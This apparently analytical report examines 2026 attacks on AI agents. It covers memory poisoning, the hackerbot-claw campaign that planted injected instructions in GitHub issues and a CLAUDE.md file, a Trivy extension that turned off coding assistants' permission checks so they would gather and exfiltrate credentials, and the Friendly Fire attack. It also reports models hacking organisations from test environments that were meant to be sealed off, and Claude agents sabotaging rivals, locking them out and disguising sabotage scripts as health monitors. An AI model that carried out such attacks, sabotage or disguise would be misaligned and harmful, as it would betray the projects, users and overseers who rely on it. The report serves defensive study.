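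The second defence looks for entries that turn up in searches on very different subjects. It scores each entry by averaging $d(q_i, q_j)$, which is one minus the similarity of two queries, over all pairs of queries. A pair counts as zero unless the entry appears in the results for both. Harmless documents scored 0 and planted ones scored between 1.48 and 1.54. None of 25 altered versions of the planted documents both escaped detection and kept its effect.

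Those scores can't be right as published, however. The system has three queries, and for any three vectors of length 1,

$$\|\mathbf{q}_1+\mathbf{q}_2+\mathbf{q}_3\|^2 = 3 + 2\,(\mathbf{q}_1\cdot\mathbf{q}_2+\mathbf{q}_1\cdot\mathbf{q}_3+\mathbf{q}_2\cdot\mathbf{q}_3) \ge 0.$$

The three similarities therefore average at least $-0.5$, and the score can't exceed 1.5. Either the formula or the numbers contain an error. The detector may still work, but a real company's glossaries and general rules are relevant to almost everything and could easily set it off. The claim that attackers can't escape it covers only attacks that use a single document.

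The third defence labels outside documents when they enter the store, and the label stays with them between sessions. When an agent retrieves a labelled document, the software removes any text that specifies which fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks, although two models sometimes inferred the forbidden fields from earlier health reports. The defence would also remove such text from genuine outside documents, such as a regulator's guidance, and the main results don't measure that loss. If an agent summarises a labelled document, the summary enters the store without the label.

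Two existing defences did much worse on these documents. FIDES, which tracks how trustworthy data is within a session, lost the data's trust label between sessions in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101. A-MemGuard, which checks memories for consensus to find suspicious ones, missed half of the planted documents. It also blocked 8 of 10 legitimate documents, which would make it nearly unusable for a company that has to consult regulations.

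### Protecting the files themselves

Agents often store their memory in ordinary files, so the operating system can protect it too. Chen and colleagues studied agents that run on a user's own computer and found that file controls either left other ways to corrupt the files or blocked the corresponding legitimate updates along with the attacks. Detectors that caught most attacks also flagged a substantial part of normal activity.

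Backups worked better and restored every corrupted file in the tests. But someone has to know when the poisoning happened to choose a safe backup, and restoring it also erases whatever the agent has properly learned since that backup.

### Flaws in real products

These success rates all come from laboratory systems, but security researchers have also shown that memory poisoning works on commercial products. Dash and colleagues list incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. *SuperLocalMemory* reports that in the Gemini case, malicious instructions persisted from one session to the next. It recommends storing memory on the user's own computer, which prevents attackers from getting in through the cloud service but doesn't stop a local agent from saving a falsehood it has read.

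Ahad and colleagues also cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. They acknowledge that the attack worked within a single session, so it is evidence about prompt injection more than about memory.

The best sign that people poison AI memory outside laboratories is a February 2026 Microsoft investigation. According to Ahad and colleagues, Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning AI assistants' memories over a 60-day period. Ahad and colleagues later describe the 31 as organisations caught in the cycle of pointless retraining, although they had earlier said these companies were doing the poisoning. Microsoft's title for its findings refers to manipulating memory "for profit" and to "AI Recommendation Poisoning", which suggests that the companies wanted assistants to recommend them.

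## An attacking agent targets AI code reviewers on GitHub, February 2026

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of well-known open-source projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of its attacks exploited common mistakes in the projects' automation. In a few, the attacker wrote text for other AI agents to read and tried to turn a project's own code reviewer or issue sorter against the project.

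### How a stranger's code can get a project's permissions

Anyone can suggest a change to a public project on GitHub by editing a copy of it and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edit. Many projects check these requests with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows when something happens in the project. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine and gets a token, which works like a password and lets the workflow post comments, edit files or do whatever else the maintainers have allowed.

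When a stranger's pull request starts a workflow through the `pull_request` trigger, the workflow's token has few permissions. The `pull_request_target` trigger gives the workflow the project's own permissions and secrets. That is safe for a job that never uses the contributed code, such as adding a label. But if the workflow downloads the stranger's code and runs any part of it, even a test script, that code can do everything the token allows.

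Some workflows are vulnerable even if they never run the contributor's files. They may paste a branch name or file name into a command, and the machine then runs any command hidden in the name, much as in SQL injection. Others start when somebody posts a particular comment, but don't check who posted it. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists these weaknesses among hackerbot-claw's targets. Robinson advises maintainers to avoid the privileged trigger, make tokens read-only by default and require approval before workflows from outside contributors run.

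None of this requires an AI on either side, but an AI reviewer gives the stranger another way to attack, because it reads their files and may do so with the project's permissions.

### The first attacks

Someone created the hackerbot-claw account on 20 February and spent the next two days setting up a profile with a running log of the account's results. In *hackerbot-claw*, written for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) reports that the profile claimed a library of nine classes of weakness with 47 sub-patterns. The profile also asked for cryptocurrency donations but received none.

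The attacks began on 27 February, shortly after 5:00 UTC. The earliest targets included a Microsoft project and datadog-iac-scanner, a tool from the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, describes the attack on the company's tool in detail.

The attacker opened a pull request with a command hidden in a file name. Datadog's review system, BewAIre, which uses language models to classify changes as harmless or malicious, raised an alert 33 seconds later. By then the workflow had already tried to run the command, but it failed. A second pull request 18 minutes later worked, and about two minutes after that the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch.

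Settings that Datadog had chosen beforehand kept the damage from going further. The token could write to the project, but company-wide rules protected the main branch and the release tags, and prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The workflow also had no critical secrets to steal. BewAIre worked well, but the second command ran within 15 seconds of the pull request's arrival, too fast for anyone to respond to an alert.

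### Two false issues at Datadog

About two hours after its first pull request, hackerbot-claw opened two issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and feature requests) on the datadog-agent project. The Datadog Agent is a monitoring program, not an AI agent. A workflow in the project has Claude read each new issue, choose a team to handle it and write an explanation for the team's Slack channel.

One issue contained instructions for Claude to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue in the project. The other contained instructions to add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing the code. That change would have achieved nothing, because it named an account that didn't exist. Both issues also included a request for a short story about the bot in place of the usual explanation.

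Claude identified both issues as attempts to manipulate it and ignored their instructions. The attacker had mentioned specific warnings in Claude's instructions and told it to disregard them. The project is public, so the attacker had probably read the workflow file.

Hamsen and colleagues add that a successful injection couldn't have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or put code into the project. It might still have applied hundreds of wrong labels or posted a strange message in Slack.

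### The Trivy takeover

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. One of Trivy's workflows used the privileged trigger. According to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), written for Pillar Security, a comment in the file stated that contributed code would never run, but the workflow loaded one of its setup steps from the contributor's copy. The workflow also held a token for Aqua's service account, aqua-bot, that worked across many of the company's projects.

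Sharma and Cohen both say hackerbot-claw stole this token on 28 February, and Cohen says the whole takeover happened within 45 minutes. The maintainers' audit logs, relayed in Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, show a slower attack that started earlier. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* adds what happened just after midnight on 27 February.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
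| 27 February, 00:18 | Another account, MegaGame10418, opens a pull request on Trivy |
| 27 February, 00:27 | The address collecting stolen data receives its last request, probably containing the token |
| 27 February, 05:12 | hackerbot-claw's campaign begins |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Someone starts using the stolen token |
| 28 February, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens a pull request on Trivy |
| 28 February, 03:47 | A commit made with the token vandalises the project's front page |
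| 1 March, 00:14 | A script deletes Trivy's past releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | The attacker renames the project and puts an empty one in its place |

The attacker therefore probably had the token about five hours before hackerbot-claw attacked anything. A Trivy maintainer believes that the same attacker ran both accounts. aqua-bot also created branches named with the robot and lobster emoji that hackerbot-claw used, so whoever ran hackerbot-claw probably had the token by then. But the theft used a well-known script that copies secrets from the machine's memory, and nothing about it required an AI agent. The most harmful part of the campaign is therefore poor evidence of what AI agents can do.

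Aqua restored the project on 1 March, but the attackers got back in and, on 19 March, published a malicious version of Trivy that stole credentials from the systems running it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both attribute this to an incomplete replacement of credentials after the first attack. It is still unclear when that replacement took place. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, infers from failed jobs that Aqua replaced the stolen token around 28 February, but Aqua says it replaced its credentials on 1 March. If Proulx is right, the attackers must have had another working credential to delete the releases.

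It is also unclear who was responsible. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) attributes both the February theft and the March release to the criminal group TeamPCP, and reports two arrests. But Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026) cites an interview in which TeamPCP's leader said the original access to Trivy came from a partner but refused to name them. Neither account establishes who ran hackerbot-claw.

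### Enlisting developers' own assistants

The stolen access also let the attacker publish two malicious versions of the Trivy extension under Aqua's name on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. Version 1.8.12 appeared on 27 February and 1.8.13 the next day. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI coding assistants in the background: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. It switched off their permission checks and gave each one it found the same written task.

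In version 1.8.12, the task was about 2,000 words long and written to look like a compliance investigation. The assistant was supposed to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them out through every channel it could find, such as email or Slack. The task in version 1.8.13 was simpler. The assistant was supposed to list the developer's tools and login tokens in a report and publish it as a new project under the developer's own GitHub account, which Cohen points out would look like normal GitHub traffic. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the extension tried to use AI tools to gather and publish sensitive information.

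The attack has no confirmed victims. Robert estimates that the exposure lasted about 34 hours. Nobody has found a public project with the name that version 1.8.13 specified, but that is little evidence about version 1.8.12, which would have sent the data elsewhere. Cohen thinks the assistants' permission systems or start-up options probably interfered with the attack, but this is a guess.

This attack would be harder for an assistant to recognise than the false issues at Datadog. The extension started the assistants itself, so its text arrived as the user's request instead of inside a document. An assistant couldn't reject the instructions because of where they appeared, and would have to judge that the task was harmful even though the user seemed to want it.

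### The replaced instructions at ambient-code

Ninety minutes after vandalising Trivy, hackerbot-claw attacked ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests automatically. The project kept its instructions for Claude in CLAUDE.md, a file that described the software's design, build commands and security rules. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of this file with instructions telling Claude to add a note to the project's front page saying that the injection had worked, save that change to the project, and post a comment approving the pull request.

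The workflow downloaded the attacker's copy of the project and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md as its main instructions, which gave the text far more authority than an ordinary file would have. Claude, running on Sonnet 4.6, still refused to follow it and began its review with a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as a routine consistency policy. Claude refused again in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

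GitHub's job summary preserved Claude's written reasoning for the second attempt. Claude noted that the CLAUDE.md it had loaded was a new version from the pull request it was reviewing, so it could see that the person asking for approval had just rewritten the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer in the example about older phones had no record of who had changed the project note. The requests were also suspicious, since a reviewer has no good reason to edit a project's front page. If a maintainer had merged a false but ordinary-looking statement weeks earlier, Claude would have had neither clue.

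Even if the attack had misled Claude, the workflow let it run only commands to view a pull request, show its changes, comment on it or list issues. Claude couldn't have edited the front page or saved changes to the project. Sharma counts these limits as a second layer of protection, but they wouldn't have stopped Claude from posting the false approval as a comment. A busy maintainer who trusted that comment might have merged the new instructions, which every later session would then have loaded.

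The other settings were much looser. Sharma compared them with the documentation for Anthropic's Claude action, the component that runs Claude in a workflow:

| Setting | Official documentation | ambient-code |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | `pull_request` in every example | `pull_request_target` |
| Access to the project's files | Read-only | Read and write |
| Who can start a review | No example admits people without write access, and the documentation calls doing so a significant security risk | Any GitHub user |
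| Whose copy the agent loads | Doesn't recommend loading the contributor's copy | The contributor's copy |

The software logged a warning that it was skipping its usual permission check, but the review went ahead. The maintainers later disabled the workflow. Cohen recommends that review tools load their instructions from the project's main branch instead of the pull request. With that setup, Claude would still have read the attacker's text as part of the proposed change, but it wouldn't have received it as its own instructions.

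### Eight targets and several different counts

On the evening of 28 February, hackerbot-claw returned to awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language. After several failed attempts, it got its code to run there and stole a token that allowed it to edit the list. The token expired after about an hour, and Cohen couldn't establish whether anyone used it before then. The account also attacked two other open-source projects, akri that same evening and RustPython on 2 March. GitHub has since removed the account.

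These are the targets that the published accounts name:

| Project | What the attacker altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A branch name | Code probably ran |
| datadog-iac-scanner | File names | Code ran, with little damage |
| datadog-agent | The text of two issues | Claude refused twice |
| Trivy | A setup step | Takeover of the project |
| ambient-code/platform | Claude's instruction file | Claude refused twice |
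| awesome-go | A checking script | Code ran and stole a token |
| akri | A version script | Code ran |
| RustPython | A branch name | An injected command started but failed |

Sharma counts seven targets, leaving out datadog-agent. Cohen counts six, leaving out RustPython as well, while BoostSecurity lists all eight. Hamsen and colleagues used the account's activity log and found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine projects.

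Sharma's post variously gives the number of successes as at least four, five and at least six, probably because the total depends on what counts as a success. Datadog's scanner, Trivy, awesome-go and akri are clear cases. Sharma's evidence for a fifth, Microsoft's project, is that a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, but Cohen considers that case unconfirmed. RustPython is a sixth only if a command that started but failed counts as a success.

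Accounts differ even on how long Datadog took to fix its workflow. Sharma says nine hours and Cohen says more than 12, but Datadog's timeline shows a fix 11 hours after the first pull request.

Leaving out datadog-agent affects the conclusions more than the totals. Sharma calls Claude's detection at ambient-code the only defence that held, and Cohen calls it the only control that stopped an attack outright. Cohen thought the two issues at Datadog were decoys, but they contained real injection attempts, which Claude also refused. Datadog's token restrictions also held after the attacker got code running.

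StepSecurity and Pillar Security both sell protection against attacks like these, so their claims about what would have worked call for some caution. Sharma says that every attack depended on a connection to the attacker's server, which StepSecurity's product would have blocked. But the attempts to manipulate Claude at ambient-code and Datadog didn't need that connection, because the attacker asked Claude to act through GitHub or on the project's own files.

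### How much the agent did by itself

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* calls the attempt at ambient-code the first documented attack by one AI on another. The evidence about Claude, the AI being attacked, is very good because the logs show what it read and how it responded. The evidence about the attacker is much weaker. The claim that it ran on Opus 4.5 comes from its own profile. BoostSecurity identifies the attacker's software as OpenClaw, the assistant used in *Agents of Chaos*, but doesn't explain how it knows.

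Cohen looked for signs of automation in the timing. In one case, 11 seconds passed between copying a project and uploading a change to the copy. That is too fast for someone to have typed the change, but Cohen notes that the attacker had probably prepared it in advance, and an ordinary script could have uploaded it.

There are also signs that a person was involved. Someone manually started 10 of the 69 runs of the workflow behind the profile, in four sessions at fairly regular times of day. Half an hour after the Trivy token theft, by Cohen's dating, the profile began updating every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which made the account less conspicuous. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote and delivered the attacks. This seems the most likely explanation, though the manual starts show only that a person was involved,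 not how much that person decided. Robert's claim that no human carried out the attack goes well beyond the evidence.

It also isn't known whether a person or the agent wrote the false instructions for Claude, so the agent may have devised the attack on ambient-code or only carried it out. Nobody has published the attacking agent's own instructions or logs, which could settle this.

Claude's four refusals are encouraging, but they are too few to show that AI reviewers are safe. An attack that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row. These attacks were also easy to spot, and the attacker gave up after two attempts on each project. More persistent attackers do better. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. They found more than 10,000 public workflows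 that use Anthropic's Claude action, so an automated attacker could try many projects and wouldn't need to succeed at any particular one.

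## Attacks on agents that do security work, 2026

Claude had to read whatever strangers submitted on GitHub, and most security work also requires agents to read material from strangers. An agent that checks software for hidden malware has to open files that may contain it, and one that investigates a break-in has to read what the intruder left behind.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes attacks on agents that read security logs. Typically, the software gives a model a batch of log entries and asks it to classify or summarise them, or to recommend a response. Servers log much of what visitors send them, so an attacker can get text into the model's context just by making a request. An assistant that summarises web pages could skip a suspicious passage with little loss, but a security agent may need that passage as evidence.

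Security agents also tend to have wide permissions, because testing a program often means running it, and stopping an intruder may mean changing settings on live systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an early study of AI security tools, reported a 100% success rate across 14 variants of an attack that planted text in the replies of servers the tools were examining.

### Friendly Fire

*Double Agents*, published by the AI Now Institute on 8 July 2026, presents an attack on two coding agents that companies also use for security reviews. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf built the attack, which they named "Friendly Fire", and tested it on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. They used Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", in which an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and the user sees only the rest.

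Researchers gave each agent a copy of geopy, a real Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked it to test the library's security. They had added a malicious program to the copy and changed the documentation so that running the program looked like part of a normal security check. The agents read the documentation, examined the program, decided it was safe and ran it on the host machine without asking for approval.

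The documentation, like the false note about older phones, gave the agent a plausible reason to do the wrong thing. It contained no blunt order that a safeguard might have caught, and running a security check fit the user's request.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the official library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency between them, but both models ran the program anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found no prompt injections in the code when asked directly whether it contained any.

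Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the experiment "numerous times, with success" but gave no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the tested setup had no sandbox and that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

A real attacker would first have to get the files into a library that somebody reviews. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, added instructions for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code caught that cruder attempt, but some other agents didn't. An attacker could also hijack a popular library and publish a poisoned update. Some companies may guard against this by having an agent inspect every update automatically, which would expose an unmonitored agent to the attack.

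### The companies' response

Friendly Fire fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws, but AI Now Institute told the companies about it anyway. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned* reports that neither company had replied to its request for comment by publication.

Anthropic did respond to a later finding about auto mode, which has been Claude Code's default since mid-August. A vendor hired by Anthropic had tested Opus 5 in auto mode on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wunderwuzzi (2026) then got an attacker's code to run in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts by asking Claude Code to summarise a website. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

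These results are compatible, because the vendor's result covers 72 fixed scenarios, while wunderwuzzi targeted one particular agent. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will do against adaptive ones.

### Should defenders stop using agents?

The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are not fit for safety-critical or national security work, and that better models can't fix the problem. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if its output informs security decisions or goes unchecked into an automated process.

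Milanov and Khlaaf don't think human approval solves the problem, because people who approve many requests stop paying attention. They also warn that sandboxes have flaws. Claude Code's sandbox had two known vulnerabilities in 2026, though Milanov and Khlaaf didn't try to break out of a sandbox.

The advice about running code follows closely from the experiment, but the advice about informing security decisions goes much further. The latter would rule out even an agent that only reads code and tells a human expert where to look, though such an agent couldn't have run the malicious program. The agent might still have wrongly called the library safe, as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in effect did, but that mistake would do less harm to a company that treats the agent's report as one opinion among several.

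In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update won't fix the weakness, but blames a setup that combines untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. The evidence supports this view better than it supports a general rule against defensive agents.

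AI Now's case also rests partly on doubts about how much AI helps attackers. If it helps them little, defenders have less reason to accept the risks of using agents. The UK AI Security Institute's December results, in which two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network, greatly weaken this argument. AI has also helped defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

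### False evidence in penetration tests

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. An AI agent doing this work learns mostly from the system's own replies. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) reviews the threats to such agents. Some attackers can tamper with a model's training, and others with an agent's tools or its messages to other agents. Dev T Y and Nath consider the most realistic attacker to be one who can only influence what the agent reads, because the system under test is itself an untrusted source.

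Although the owner wants an honest test, others may have reason to give the testing agent false replies. A criminal who is already inside the system would like the test to miss the way in, and a supplier may want its product to pass. Criminals' own agents also face false replies from traps that defenders set.

False evidence can lead an agent to report a weakness that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Missing one is usually worse, because the owner gets a reassuring report and doesn't fix the weakness. Tampering may be hard to recognise afterwards. Dev T Y and Nath cite an analysis suggesting that some of the successes these agents report are hallucinated, so a wrong finding isn't by itself evidence of an attack.

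Agents are bad at judging whether a system is deceiving them unless someone tells them what to look for. *Rouxii* tested two existing attacking agents on honeypots without such help. PentestGPT correctly identified 11% of honeypots and wrongly flagged 13.2% of real systems, while HackingBuddy identified 16% and wrongly flagged 17.7%. Both agents were slightly more likely to flag a real system than a honeypot, so their warnings did not help tell the two apart.

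#### Actions outside the agreed limits

False evidence can also lead the agent to run an unsafe command, attack the wrong weakness or stray into a system that the owner never agreed to have tested. Dev T Y and Nath use the term "policy proximity" for the tiny difference in meaning between a permitted command and a forbidden one. For example, an authorized scan may become a crime if the agent runs it on the next address instead.

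Ordinary guardrails are a poor fit for agents that do security work, because a model that refuses to attack anything can't do a penetration test. To do one, the model has to keep track of which targets are allowed while it reads material that may mislead it about them.

Dev T Y and Nath rated 20 systems for exposure to different kinds of attack. These are the numbers they rated as highly exposed:

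| Kind of attack | Single-agent systems (of 9) | Multi-agent systems (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text while the agent works | 5 | 10 |
| Poisoned memory or reference material | 1 | 7 |
| Attacks through tools and commands | 3 | 10 |

The multi-agent systems look much worse, partly because more of them have memory and they have more connections to attack. But the ratings are based on published designs rather than tests. A system gets a high rating if its design is directly exposed and its paper reports no protection, so some of these systems may have defences their developers didn't write about. Most of the systems were built around GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now very old.

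*ATOBench* (2026) sets up a test that could replace such ratings. The same agent examines web applications in clean runs and in runs with altered replies, without being told which replies are altered or what result to expect. The clean runs matter because the effect of deception can't be measured on an agent that finds nothing even without it.

An authorised tester has an advantage over a criminal because the owner who commissioned the test can supply the target's source code, configuration and logs. The attacking agent in *AgentTrap* can't see any of these. With them, the tester's agent, or a person checking its report, could verify a surprising reply from the target.

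### What Check Point's detections count

Laboratory attacks don't show how often agents encounter hostile text in ordinary use. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious texts rose fivefold between March and May 2026, when they approached 1% of observed prompts. Detections of short ones stayed broadly stable, so the rise was narrower than SmarterArticles reported.

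Long texts are more typical of injections that arrive in web pages and documents, but length is only a proxy for indirect prompt injection. This pattern therefore doesn't establish the fivefold rise in indirect injections claimed by a headline in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*. Check Point Research more carefully says that the pattern "suggests" indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice.

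A detection means that a filter flagged some text. It doesn't mean that an agent obeyed the text or that anyone suffered harm, and the filter may have been wrong. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that really contain an injection, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. The detection rate is then

$$d = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose the filter catches 80% of injections and flags 1% of all prompts. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, about 0.6% of all prompts contain an injection. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, false alarms alone could account for every flag, and there may be no injections at all. These false-alarm rates are realistic, since the lowest two among the filters Dash and colleagues tested were 0.3% and 1%.

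A constant rate of false alarms couldn't produce a fivefold rise, but a change in what the prompts contained may explain part of it. Check Point notes that prompts grew to include large blocks of web pages, documents and tool output as more companies adopted agents. Some of that material will be articles about prompt injection, which can easily set off a filter.

### Injections on the public web

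Google ran into this problem when it searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Simple searches for typical injection phrases mostly returned research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results.

Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. Others contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but these were few and crude, and often looked like experiments by the website's owner. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The true number may be higher because Google's archive leaves out most social media and the search could miss injections with unusual wording.

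Check Point Research cites another study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted injections, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. The rate per address measures something different from the 1% of prompts, because the prompts Check Point observes are not a random sample of the web and can include attacks typed in by users.

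Even a few prompt injections can matter if the agent that reads them is powerful enough. The security company Forcepoint found ten on live websites, whose aims included fraud and the theft of access keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani calls an AI that can only summarise pages low-risk, but one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. Many security agents are closer to the second kind.

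### Criminal interest

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The article draws on *Notes from Underground*, in which the security company Proofpoint described sellers on closed forums offering software that puts injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invites and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

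Such tools would let people with little skill attempt these attacks, but an advertisement isn't evidence that a product works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs as its author intended. It also says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers, not from real attacks. It speculates that this is because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

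Proofpoint mentions one real attack on an AI doing protective work. The research group Unit 42 found a scam page with text meant to persuade AI advertising reviewers to approve it. Like the code reviewers on GitHub, those systems had to read malicious material in order to reject it.

### Agents as the originators

None of this shows that AI agents commonly devise attacks on one another. We can't tell from a detection in Check Point's data who wrote the text. Google mostly found website owners running experiments or pranks, although one promotional text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The criminals' software also generates injections automatically, but a person buys it and chooses what it should do.

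Agents have originated other kinds of attacks besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Chan reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found its models had hacked three organisations during tests. It discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. Michigan Public adds that Anthropic saw no sign that its models, unlike OpenAI's, were trying to cheat on their tests.

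The models in these incidents attacked organisations' systems, not their AI agents. The attacks on GitHub's code reviewers remain the closest known case of one agent trying to mislead another, but it is still unclear whether the agent or its operator wrote the text.

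## Agents with conflicting tasks sabotage each other, August 2026

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people gave three agents tasks that couldn't all succeed, and the agents attacked each other's work. Nobody had planted any text or told them to fight, so there is much less doubt than in the GitHub attacks that the agents came up with the sabotage themselves.

### Three agents and one program

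Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine ran an application's backend (the part users don't see), which was written in Python. The researchers told each agent to move this backend to a new programming language, and gave each one a different language from the others. The three languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. No agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours.

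Only one version could replace the Python backend, so at most one agent could finish its task as ordered. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to stop each other. One noted in its reasoning that it had root access (full administrator rights).

The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. The models included Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the newer Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and two from Anthropic's more capable Mythos class, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

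### From interference to sabotage

The conflict could start with agents doing their jobs. Suppose the Rust agent deploys its version just after the TypeScript agent deploys its own. The TypeScript agent checks its work and finds that its program has stopped. Its context contains its orders and past work, but nothing about the two other agents or their orders. It restarts the program and writes a script to keep it running. The Rust agent then finds that something keeps removing its version. Each agent's work therefore looks like an attack to the other.

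Anthropic found that all the models quickly assumed the others were getting in their way on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts on the shared machine and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and shut them down. Opus 4.6 planned to make its program look like a rival's, and Opus 4.8 disguised a sabotage script as a system health monitor. Some agents planted malicious code that seemed to belong to another agent, which could have turned the third agent against the wrong rival.

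Mistaking a colleague for an enemy only partly explains this behaviour. In one run, Mythos Preview realised that the other two agents might be doing legitimate work. It considered taking away their access and noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable. An agent that assumes good faith may therefore still lock out a colleague if their orders are incompatible.

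LobsterBlog's *The Help Was the Harm* argues that the same capability makes an agent both useful and dangerous. This fits the early stages of the conflict well, since models can now work for longer partly because they clear more obstacles without help, and here the obstacle was another agent. It fits the endings less well, because some capable models were also good at making peace.

Anthropic's examples of the sabotage are lockouts, scripts that repeatedly kill programs, and disguised code. None of them clearly shows a program copying itself to new places, as the email worm Morris II did, although Anthropic describes the sabotage as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware" and several headlines repeated the phrase. The experiment is good evidence that agents will sabotage each other, but it only weakly supports the claim that they will write worms to do it.

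### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out, for instance by disabling their accounts |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents give up and refuse to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The agents reach none of these endings |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. *When Agents Fight* (2026), by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 ended by force, as did 60% with the older Opus 4.6. Most of their other episodes seem never to have settled. With 120 episodes, a share near 60% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the difference between these two models could be due to chance. Their gap with Mythos 5 is too large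 for that, since neither can have reached a truce in more than about 40% of episodes.

Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours. But models with greater general ability didn't always reach truces more often, since Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces.

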